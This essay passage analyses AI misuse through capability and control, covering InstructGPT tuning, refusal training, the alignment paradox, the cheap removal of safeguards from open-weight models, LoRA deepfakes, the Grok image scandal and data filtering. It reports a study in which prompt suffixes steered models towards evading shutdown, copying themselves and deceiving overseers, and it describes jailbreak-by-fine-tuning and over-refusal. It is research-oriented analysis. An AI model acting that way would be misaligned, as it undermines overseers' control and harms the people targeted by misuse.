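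3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the software adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and it required no new human ratings.

The reward model turns a ranking into arithmetic. If it scores two answers r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

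Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the rankings as well as possible. The fit could never be perfect, because the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

In the third step, the model might drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. OpenAI therefore had the software maximise the score minus a penalty:

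r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₁(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y to prompt x, π₁(y | x) is that probability at the end of step 1, and β sets how heavily drift counts. Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing ordinary text back into the training repaired most but not all of this damage, so the tuning made the model easier to control but slightly less capable.

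### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The two models have the same design, and GPT-3's greater size gave it much more knowledge and general ability. Labelers preferred the smaller model because it had been trained to follow requests. In terms of P = C × S, if the small model had a third of GPT-3's capability on these tasks, the tuning must have more than tripled control to put it ahead.

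The full-sized InstructGPT, which started from the same parameters as GPT-3, won 85% of direct comparisons with it. Two of the researchers also spent an hour each looking for the best text to put in front of GPT-3's prompts. Adding the best text they found raised GPT-3's share of wins from 15% to 29%. So a skilled user could recover some of the missing control through prompting, but not nearly all of it.

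Labelers may prefer an answer simply for its tone, so their preference isn't quite a measure of control, but they also recorded particular faults. InstructGPT more often kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Labelers who had not worked on the training data preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as those who had. Labelers also preferred it on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

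A more serious limit is the kind of task. In nearly half of the prompts, customers asked the model to generate text, such as a short story, and even a small model can write a passable story. The result probably carries over to spam, abuse and simple propaganda, but it is weak evidence about cyberattacks, because a small model might interpret the request correctly and still fail to write a working one.

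InstructGPT also followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although its training data contained very little of either. GPT-3 could do both, but it needed more careful prompting. This suggests that the training taught InstructGPT a general habit of doing what the user asks, which would carry over to harmful tasks that weren't in the training data.

Developers have since handed much of the labelers' work to other models. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model score another's answers against criteria written for each prompt. Whenever the scoring model judged two answers to a prompt equally good, it added a requirement to make the prompt harder. This method raised a small model's average on three tests of following complicated instructions from 49.1 to 52.0 out of 100, compared with 50.5 when the prompts stayed the same.

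Instruction tuning did not give users complete control over models. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of claims and asked for a text that contained all of them and nothing else. Even the best models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed in over 70% of cases. Those models are now old. Further tuning for this one skill raised a small Llama model's score, which penalizes both omissions and additions, from 69.1% to 91.0%, another large gain in control without a larger model.

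### What happened when users asked for toxic text

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT on prompts that tend to draw out offensive text. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were told to be respectful, but the two were about equally toxic without that instruction. When both were told to be toxic, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than those of a GPT-3 of the same size.

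So the training had made the outputs depend more on whether the user asked for toxic or non-toxic text, rather than making them less toxic in general. The models were the same size, so greater capability is unlikely to explain the extra toxicity.

The researchers drew the same conclusion, writing that making models better at following users' intentions also makes them "easier to misuse", for instance to produce misinformation or abusive content. They said that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually followed a user's instructions even when doing so could cause harm. InstructGPT was thus a step towards the steerable models that the GPT-3 paper had expected to interest attackers.

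This was partly OpenAI's choice. During training, labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful. The researchers left refusals for later because harm depends on context. For example, toxic text is harmful in a customer-service chat but useful to someone building a filter to detect it. The researchers had initially asked labelers to mark potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the text.

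### Refusal training

Refusal training is meant to solve that problem by blocking unauthorised control while preserving authorised control. The InstructGPT method can do this with different data. Labelers write refusals to harmful requests and rank those refusals above compliant responses, which trains the reward model to score refusals higher.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe two later methods that start from written rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a set of principles guides the criticism and revision of answers, and the resulting preferences replace the human rankings. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. Changing the rules takes less work than collecting new human judgments.

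A model needs to understand a request both to refuse it when it should and to carry it out well. Suppose somebody asks for an urgent email that gets a bank's customers to confirm their passwords, without mentioning fraud. To refuse, the model has to work out what the email is for, which would also help it write a convincing one. A filter that blocks the word "phishing" doesn't need this understanding, but it would miss this request and block the bank's own warning to customers about phishing.

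*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) illustrates the overlap with a test of GPT-5.2, using multiple-choice questions in which some answers were plainly bad behaviour for an AI. The model chose those answers less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when instructed to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. In the second case it was only identifying bad answers, not acting on them, so this was not misuse. But the model could hardly have avoided the bad answers so consistently in the first case without being able to recognise them.

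Better understanding should make refusals more accurate, but an overcautious model, though safer against one user, is worse for many others. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that removing harmful capabilities competes with avoiding excessive refusals and keeping the model generally useful.

Governments sometimes decide what counts as authorised. According to Ball and Hackemann, China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The same training that stops a model from helping with fraud can also stop it from answering questions about history.

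No leading company had managed to stop users from getting around refusals by the time Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025).

### Hoscilowicz's comparison of tuning and size

If tuning makes a model respond more strongly to whoever is steering it, the effect should show up when two people steer the same model in opposite directions. In January 2026, Hoscilowicz tested this on 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models from Qwen3, an open-weight family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Each size came in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a "thinking" version tuned for longer reasoning.

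The test had 76 written scenarios designed to bring out behaviour developers don't want from an AI, such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or deceiving its overseers. Hoscilowicz ended each prompt with one of two short suffixes. One encouraged the model to put finishing its task first and keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be transparent and accept being overruled. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed the unwanted behaviour. The difference between the rates of unwanted behaviour under the two suffixes measures how far a sentence or two could steer the model.

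| Model | Unwanted behaviour when encouraged | When discouraged | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |
| 4B instruction-tuned | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| 4B thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| 30B base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
| 30B instruction-tuned | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
| 30B thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |

Instruction tuning widened the gap by 25 points at 4B and by 44 points at 30B. Going from 4B to 30B narrowed the gap by 8 points for the base models and widened it by 11 for the instruction-tuned ones. Tuning therefore had a larger effect than size in this test, and its effect was larger at 30B, which is roughly what one would expect if capability and control multiply.

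At 30B, the tuned model showed the unwanted behaviour 23 percentage points less often than the base model when the suffix discouraged it and 22 points more often when the suffix encouraged it. At 4B, tuning mainly made the model better at suppressing the behaviour when the suffix discouraged it. With the encouraging suffix, the instruction-tuned models produced more of the unwanted behaviour than the base models, even though they refused 11% to 13% of the time and the base models never refused.

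The test is small, with seventy-six scenarios and one answer to each, and Hoscilowicz advises against reading anything into differences of a few points. The automatic judge may also make systematic mistakes. Most importantly, the scenarios are only a proxy for misuse. They test whether a model describes resisting its overseers in a made-up story, for example by evading shutdown, and not whether it helps someone commit a crime.

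The rates also leave out nonsensical answers, which only the base models gave. The 4B base model's 65.91%, for example, can only be 29 out of 44 remaining answers. Someone trying to use the model would count nonsense as a failure of control, so in this respect the table probably understates the effect of tuning.

The Qwen3 comparison may understate the effect of instruction tuning for another reason. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that base models in the earlier Qwen-2.5 family could already follow instructions. If the same is true of Qwen3, its base models don't really show how a model behaves without such training. The same study compared seven pairs of base and tuned models on explaining things by analogy, and found an internal pattern for this skill in every base model. In the Gemma-2 base models, strengthening the pattern changed the output but produced noise instead of analogies.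 This fits the view that the ability was present before users could reach it, although in Qwen-2.5 the link between the pattern and the output seemed to come from the original training, not from instruction tuning.

Tuning does not always matter most in large models either. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) changed a model's choice of software tool by altering its internal activity instead of its prompt. Among Gemma 3 models above the very smallest, tuned versions had the least advantage over base models at 27 billion parameters, where base models sometimes did just as well. Someone who can access a model's internals may therefore depend less on the developer's tuning than someone who can only type prompts.

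### The AI alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, go further and argue that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for an adversary to give it the opposite values.

1. To behave well, a model has to be able to tell good behaviour from bad. Developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad behaviour, as the word "harmlessness" shows.
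2. Alignment training gives the model a sharper sense of this difference, according to the values of the people who train it.
3. As the difference gets sharper, it also becomes more separate from everything else the model has learned, such as grammar or chemistry.
4. An adversary who can reverse this one distinction gets a model with opposite values and all its skills intact.
5. Better alignment may therefore make a model easier to misalign.

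A model very likely needs to recognise bad behaviour in order to avoid it. It is less certain that good training separates values from skills, and most of the argument in *The AI Alignment Paradox* depends on this. A model might instead learn honesty slightly differently for each of many kinds of question, which would leave no single distinction to reverse. The paper is an opinion column that sketches three examples and asks other researchers to study the problem formally. West and Aydin did not run a direct test, which would involve aligning copies of one model to different degrees and measuring how much effort it takes to reverse each copy's alignment.

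The InstructGPT toxicity result is not a clear example of the paradox, although it looks like one. OpenAI had not yet trained that model to refuse, so users could get toxic text by asking for it, without having to reverse the model's values. Hoscilowicz's results come somewhat closer. The 30B instruction-tuned model had the lowest rate of unwanted behaviour when discouraged and tied for the highest when encouraged. But the two instruction-tuned models differed by only 1.4 points when discouraged, or about one scenario, which is far too little to show that one was better aligned than the other.

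The paradox also doesn't imply that refusal training is worse than none. It compares well-aligned models with less well-aligned ones, and an attacker has no need to reverse the alignment of an instruction-tuned model that never refuses.

### Replies to the paradox

Most people who ask a model for something harmful are not skilled adversaries. A refusal slows them down, and many will give up. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the related point that misuse by users depends heavily on their skills and resources. Neither they nor West and Aydin measure how many people a refusal deters, but an example with invented numbers shows why that matters.

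Suppose that 950 casual users and 50 skilled, persistent users want a forbidden output. With weak refusals, 10% of the casual users (95 people) and 60% of the persistent ones (30 people) succeed. The developer then improves the refusals. The success rate falls to 1% among casual users (about 10 people) but, because the paradox holds, rises to 80% among persistent ones (40 people). The total falls from 125 people to about 50.

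If everyone who succeeds does the same amount of harm, the improvement is clearly worthwhile. But if a persistent user does ten times as much harm as a casual one, total harm rises slightly, from 395 units to about 410. So even if the paradox is true, it could matter little for insults or simple scams, which anyone can carry out, and a great deal for crimes that only a few skilled people would attempt.

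Companies that host their models have defences besides refusals. Ouyang and colleagues listed several in 2022: allowing only certain applications, monitoring for misuse, cutting off customers who break the rules, and limiting how much text each customer can generate. Limiting volume helps against spam even when each message looks innocent and the model doesn't refuse to write it. A company can't enforce any of these measures on someone who has downloaded the weights.

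Großmann doubts that monitoring can be reliable. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently powerful system, whether an action will cause harm. Ball and colleagues showed that it is possible to build models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but a bank can catch most card fraud without one, and Großmann accepts that narrower problems may be solvable.

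A more practical difficulty is that harmless-looking requests can together enable harm. Großmann gives the example of a small hacking group that encounters an unfamiliar computer system and would normally give up. A model that explains the system and helps interpret its logs has done nothing forbidden at any one step, yet it may have removed the obstacle that would have stopped the group. A monitor would have to judge the whole series of requests, which the group could spread over several accounts.

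The paradox also assumes that an adversary can redirect the model's obedience. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that alignment need not mean doing whatever the current user wants. In principle, developers could align a model with the interests of everyone its actions affect. A capable model with a stable goal of resisting misuse would then refuse to help a fraudster but would help the fraudster's bank. They also distinguish a model whose goals match people's current wishes from one whose goals change as those wishes change. The second kind allows longer and more elaborate misuse because it stays useful when the user's plans change.

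They are less optimistic about practice. They argue that serious misuse would be very hard without any alignment, because alignment techniques make a model predictable and useful. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more likely to pass on dangerous information, and training for harmlessness counters this only as long as it holds. Customers also don't want an assistant that argues with them, and safety researchers want models that people can correct, which might let others redirect those models too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are writing about hypothetical future systems that outperform humans at almost everything, and they call their conclusion speculative.

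Even a model built to help only honest users would need some way to recognise them. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how selectively an AI can help when it cannot tell users apart. They consider a defender and an attacker in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, with an AI advising both without knowing which is which. The attacker can work out anything the defender can. In almost all such contests, knowing the defender's best strategy makes the attacker's best strategy much easier to calculate. The AI therefore cannot always give the defender full help without also giving the attacker full help.

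A simple game shows how much the effect of an AI's advice depends on who hears it. A defender and an opponent each choose one of two places to search for a hidden treasure worth 1. If they choose the same place, they get half each on average. Otherwise, the one who chose correctly gets it all. With no advice, each can expect 0.5. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender can expect 0.75. If it tells both, they go to the same place and each can again expect 0.5.

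The conflict disappears if only the right person receives the advice, so checking who customers are could achieve something that refusal training cannot. Mattsson and colleagues also found games in which revealing only part of the information helps the defender but not the attacker. Most real requests are also not pure contests. A bread recipe, for example, helps a fraudster and an honest person equally and harms nobody. The proof applies best to subjects such as computer security, where explaining how to defend a system may also reveal how to attack it.

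Aydin, West and three other researchers have since proposed a way out of the paradox. In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025), they call for developers to build values into the training text from the beginning instead of adding them once a model already has its skills. For example, a lesson on forestry would come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the forest. They expect this training to make a model's knowledge and values much harder to separate, which would leave an adversary with no distinct set of values to reverse.

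Aydin and colleagues report no experiment, so nobody knows whether this would work. It would also reduce authorised users' control over the model. They acknowledge that such a model might not easily switch roles or adapt to very different goals, and many businesses pay for a general-purpose model because it can do both.

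## 2022–2026: Fine-tuning of openly released models

Refusal training works only if users cannot alter the model, and a developer who has published the weights cannot recall the copies. People have used fine-tuning to remove refusals, to make image models depict a chosen person, and to try to teach a model facts it lacks. Removing refusals or adding a face mainly gives users more control, while teaching new facts would increase capability, so the results help show whether control or capability was limiting misuse.

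### Removing refusals

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers whom it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that someone soon posted a download link on the forum 4chan and that copies spread quickly. Fortune (2023) described how the leak intensified a debate over openness. Some researchers thought outside scrutiny would make models safer, while critics thought open access would mainly help people who wanted to manipulate the models.

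LLaMA was a base model. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison called the lack of instruction tuning LLaMA's biggest weakness. Like GPT-3's first users, people with the leaked weights had a model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

In March 2023, Stanford researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples of following instructions, for less than $600 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). In preliminary tests with single requests, the resulting model behaved much like text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned model that OpenAI offered through its API. Similar behaviour in short exchanges doesn't mean the two models had equal knowledge. Still, the researchers had achieved a rough version of InstructGPT's controllability, for which OpenAI had needed some 40 contractors and tens of thousands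 of prompts.

The team took its public demo offline on 21 March because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but left the code online, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). *Runaway LLaMA* noted that the team also withheld the tuned weights while it talked to Meta. These steps can't have kept others from using the method for long, since anyone with the leaked LLaMA could repeat the training.

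Alpaca made a model better at following ordinary requests, and removing a model's safeguards turned out to be even cheaper. In July 2023 Meta openly published its next models, Llama 2, including chat versions with refusal training. Within two days people had posted "uncensored" copies of the 7-billion-parameter version, according to Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Undoing the refusals in the 70-billion-parameter version cost about $200. Gopal and colleagues estimated that renting the computers to train such a model from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million, so removing its safeguards cost less than 0.01% as much. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, adds that people who run a model on their own hardware can also switch off any filters placed around it.

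Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training leaves the model's underlying knowledge largely intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" and rarely changes the underlying abilities. Several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, had consistently undone the protections that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed. Fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally.

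The price of removing a model's safeguards has stayed low. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an analysis of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the model's safeguards were removed for about $1,200. Most people don't have to pay even that, because others share models whose safeguards they have already removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed. The labels don't show how well the models work, and many of the models are probably variants of one another.

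Gopal and colleagues also tested what users could get from a model without refusals. At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 17 people spent one to three hours trying to find out how a terrorist might obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The organisers chose this virus partly because people today have some immunity to it, so a release would probably not start a pandemic. Each participant questioned two versions of the largest Llama 2, one with refusals and one without, and could also search the web.

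The organisers told participants to state their pretended intentions openly in every request. They wanted the version with refusals to stand in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and requests that admit harmful intent are the easiest to refuse. Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely. The version with refusals turned down almost everything they asked, while the other version nearly always tried to answer. All but one participant said the version without refusals was much more helpful.

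Even so, no participant obtained all the necessary information, although one came very close. The model invented facts and citations, and participants lost a lot of time following them up. In the organisers' tests, a user who could recognise the false answers needed only about half an hour.

Both versions had much the same knowledge, so the contrast between them comes mostly from the refusals. Once the refusals were gone, the limit was the model's errors, which are a matter of capability. The event did not test practical laboratory work, which would have come next. The contrast also exaggerates how well refusals work against a real attacker, who would lie about the purpose. Gopal and colleagues acknowledged that the version with refusals would provide the same information to someone who worked hard enough to get around them.

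The main objection is that no group worked with the internet alone, so the experiment can't show whether the model gave any uplift. *Propaganda or Science* raises a similar complaint about a policy paper that argued against releasing powerful open models. Apart from unpublished data held by Anthropic, that paper's only evidence on biological weapons was one experiment without a control group.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information is available elsewhere. They argued that a model makes it quicker to understand and judge, and that this ease affects what people attempt. This is plausible, and it fits a definition of control that includes time and effort. But testing whether a model is quicker than searching would have required an internet-only group, which the study lacked. The study is therefore good evidence that refusals on open models are easy to remove, but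 very weak evidence about how much harm follows.

### Adding a target

By late 2022 anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models from Stability AI, and make realistic pictures of people, though usually of strangers. If someone wanted to humiliate a colleague, even a detailed description would not produce that colleague's face unless the model had been trained on pictures of them.

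A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made it cheap to add the face. An image model stores much of what it has learned in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W as it is and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows together contain only 16,000. Training therefore takes far less memory, and the correction is a small add-on file that other people can download and use with their own copy of the model. The technique has many ordinary uses, such as teaching a model an illustrator's style or the look of a product.

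Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted how often people used fine-tuning to depict real individuals. They looked mainly at Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Between November 2022 and December 2024, people uploaded 34,439 models that they labelled "Celebrity", and users downloaded them 14.9 million times. About 80% were LoRA files. Some creators used as few as 20 pictures of the person, and online guides advertised training times of around 15 minutes on consumer hardware.

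The researchers then checked a smaller set of models on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. Of the 2,083 models in this set that depicted an identifiable person, 96% depicted women. Not all the targets were famous, and one person whose model was labeled "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one model, but a few were extremely active, including one account that had uploaded 975.

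These figures don't measure how many abusive images people made. A download can lead to no images or to thousands, and some users may have wanted an innocent portrait. Only 14.5% of the models had the label "sexy" and 0.2% the label "nude", but Civitai bans sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that use. The count also leaves out models that people kept to themselves or shared in private groups.

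New uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image model, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Flux made better pictures than earlier open models and was also cheaper to customise, so capability and control rose together. Hawkins and colleagues think efficient fine-tuning was the main cause, because most of the models are LoRA files. But people who only wanted better pictures would have used LoRA too, so the file type alone doesn't show which improvement mattered more. People were also making these models before Flux. In the hand-checked set, Civitai users had downloaded models based on Stable Diffusion about 759,000 times and models based on Flux about 722,000 times, though the older models had been available longer.

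Capability, as defined here, includes what a model can do after the best available training. Producing a particular person's likeness was therefore within a model's capability from the start, and LoRA made it easier. The objection that an add-on file increases capability by adding new information still has some force, because the model had no information about what a private individual looks like.

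The Grok scandal of January 2026 does not raise this difficulty, because the users did no training. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, can answer posts on X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025 it began carrying out large numbers of requests to alter photographs that other people had posted. Fortune (2026) found that a short typed request was enough to get an altered photograph showing a woman in revealing clothing.

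The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted on X between 31 December and 8 January, up fourteenfold from 311,762 in the nine days before Musk posted about the feature. At least 1.8 million of the images were sexualised pictures of women, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated a higher total for the 11 days from 29 December. It sampled 20,000 images and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. Applying that share to about 4.6 million images gives roughly 3 million. If the sample was random, the sampling error would be only about 30,000 either way, so misclassification is a bigger worry. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) puts the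 number likely to depict minors at 23,000.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and on 14 January it said Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, as Holyrood reported. The New York Times found that the first step significantly reduced the number of images and that Grok largely ignored such requests after the second. The Centre for Information Resilience, a research organisation, concluded in *Grok'd* that even basic safeguards can effectively stem this kind of abuse.

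This is unusually strong evidence for control as the limit. The image generator was already on the market in 2025, and it almost certainly did not become fourteen times more capable over the New Year. Instead, it became much easier for users to target a particular person with it. When X made that harder again, the number fell, although the generator could still produce images as well as before. Most of the evidence from earlier years comes from periods in which capability and control rose together, whereas here control rose and fell within about two weeks.

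Other factors probably explain part of the rise. Musk's posts gave the feature enormous publicity, and Grok published its pictures as public replies, so users didn't have to distribute them. The fourteenfold figure also counts every image, including harmless ones. But these factors don't explain why the number fell when X restricted who could request images and what they could request.

Users mostly didn't need to defeat a safeguard. Grok typically refused to generate nudity but complied with requests for revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Much of the abuse therefore came from requests that xAI allowed, so a better defence against clever prompts would have made little difference.

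IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation in June that still found explicit AI-generated material on Grok's own platform despite the restrictions. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, was still giving updates on its Grok investigation in October. But X could at least withdraw the control it had given people, whereas Civitai can delete an add-on file from its website but not the copies people have already downloaded.

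### Adding missing knowledge

Fine-tuning has been less successful at teaching models facts. Gopal and colleagues spent about $20 training their refusal-free model on virology papers and saw no appreciable improvement in its accuracy or ability. The training run was small and the model may already have been trained on much of the material, so the result is weak evidence of what a more determined effort could do. A better test starts with a model that has never been trained on the facts.

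O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built such models. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the text. For the others, they first used one or two filtering steps to remove documents that might teach something relevant to biological weapons.

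1. A program looked for terms from a list that the researchers had compiled from some 24,000 biology documents. It let through every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of them.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and tried to separate the hazardous ones from ordinary biology.

The strictest filter skipped the second step and discarded everything the program had flagged. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

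O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless biology related to dangerous knowledge, so their results are only indirect evidence of what the models knew about the dangerous material itself. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a harder format in which a model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format, and their scores on tests of general ability were not noticeably lower.

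O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning each model for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, over more than ten times as much training as earlier protections had withstood. One of those protections, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics after it has learned them. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled it, but the same training had no effect on what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

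The earlier illustration, P = C × S, helps show why the two approaches behave differently. In that example, removing the refusals could raise performance on a forbidden request from 0.08 to 0.72. Suppose the developer relies on filtering instead, which cuts capability on the hazardous task to 0.05 and leaves control at 0.9. Performance is then 0.045, and even perfect control would raise it only to 0.05. To raise it further, an attacker has to rebuild the missing knowledge, which removing refusals doesn't do.

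It is less clear whether rebuilding it is hard enough. Each of the researchers' attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and they note that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power. Another group had spent more than $200,000 on the datasets and tests used in these experiments, and genuinely dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured how the effort of collecting such text relates to what a model learns from it.

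An attacker can also get around filtering without training the model further. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Filtering had removed particular facts but not the ability to read a passage and use it, so an attacker can supply the missing facts with the right documents or a search tool that finds them.

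Circuit breaking did help against this, because it interfered with the model's use of biological text in the prompt. Models with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one alone. But no combination held when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the relevant passage.

Filtering lowers a model's capability only for people who can't supply the missing documents, so the seriousness of this weakness depends on who can find them. O'Brien and colleagues note that if an ordinary search turns up the text, the person could have read it without the model. The uplift is then probably small, though it may not be zero, because a model can explain a difficult paper to someone who wouldn't understand it alone. Filtering protects better when the text is hard to find.

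A company that keeps its weights private could use the same weakness by training a model without the hazardous knowledge and connecting it to a restricted library only when a trusted researcher is asking. Unauthorised users would then have a model that lacks the knowledge, not just one that refuses to share it.

Filtering training data appears to work for facts but not for bad behaviour in general. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up rudeness or willingness to help with a crime from almost anywhere, because neither depends on precise information, whereas a laboratory fact appears in relatively few documents. A model may also need to have seen some bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it, which is close to the starting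 point of West and Aydin's paradox. Filtering would then offer some protection against biological weapons but very little against harassment, scams or sexualised images.

All of these models were small, had no instruction tuning and were weaker than other open models of their size. The tests used short questions, not realistic tasks, and a cleverer attack might have succeeded. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so the technique can't protect models that are already public. Before releasing a model, developers can at least fine-tune it for misuse themselves to find out what an attacker would gain, as OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes for the open model gpt-oss.

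### The marginal-risk argument

Showing that a modified open model will help with something harmful isn't enough to show that releasing it made the world more dangerous. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that what matters is marginal risk, the additional risk from an open model compared with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. They propose that any study of misuse should do six things:

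1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defences that exist already;
4. give evidence of the additional risk from open models;
5. consider how easily people could defend against it;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. One of the six, by Gopal and colleagues, neither assessed the existing risk nor gave evidence of additional risk. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily mistaken.

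They then worked through two examples and reached very different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for finding security flaws in software. Attackers had long had automated tools for this, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to the systems they were protecting.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from open models to be considerable for sexual images of real people. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and one automated service on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 by 2020. But people could fine-tune an open model to depict a chosen person, and once somebody had shared the fine-tuned model, others with no skill could use it. Many image models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, so it was too late to stop them spreading. Kapoor and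 colleagues thought it was more practical to act against the fine-tuned models and the websites that spread the pictures.

The contrast fits the distinction between capability and control quite well, because easier control added much more risk where capability was already sufficient. Older tools could already produce harmful images, but only for people with the skill or patience to use them. Open models removed that requirement, which added a lot of risk. With security flaws, easy access to a model added very little risk as long as the model was no better than the tools attackers already had.

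A finding of low marginal risk may therefore no longer hold once models become more capable. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the risk would change along with models and defences. Their conclusion about security flaws explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

By September 2026 that assumption needed checking again. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3, an open model, with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had declined to release publicly because of the danger. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On a second test it succeeded in 4% of tasks, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and none for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. It also took a day to find several unknown flaws in a popular browser, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. Vonk's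 report covers tests in isolated environments, not crimes, and defenders can download GLM-5.3 too. But the 2024 conclusion rested on what open models could do at the time, so it can't support a claim that releasing a model like GLM-5.3 adds little risk.

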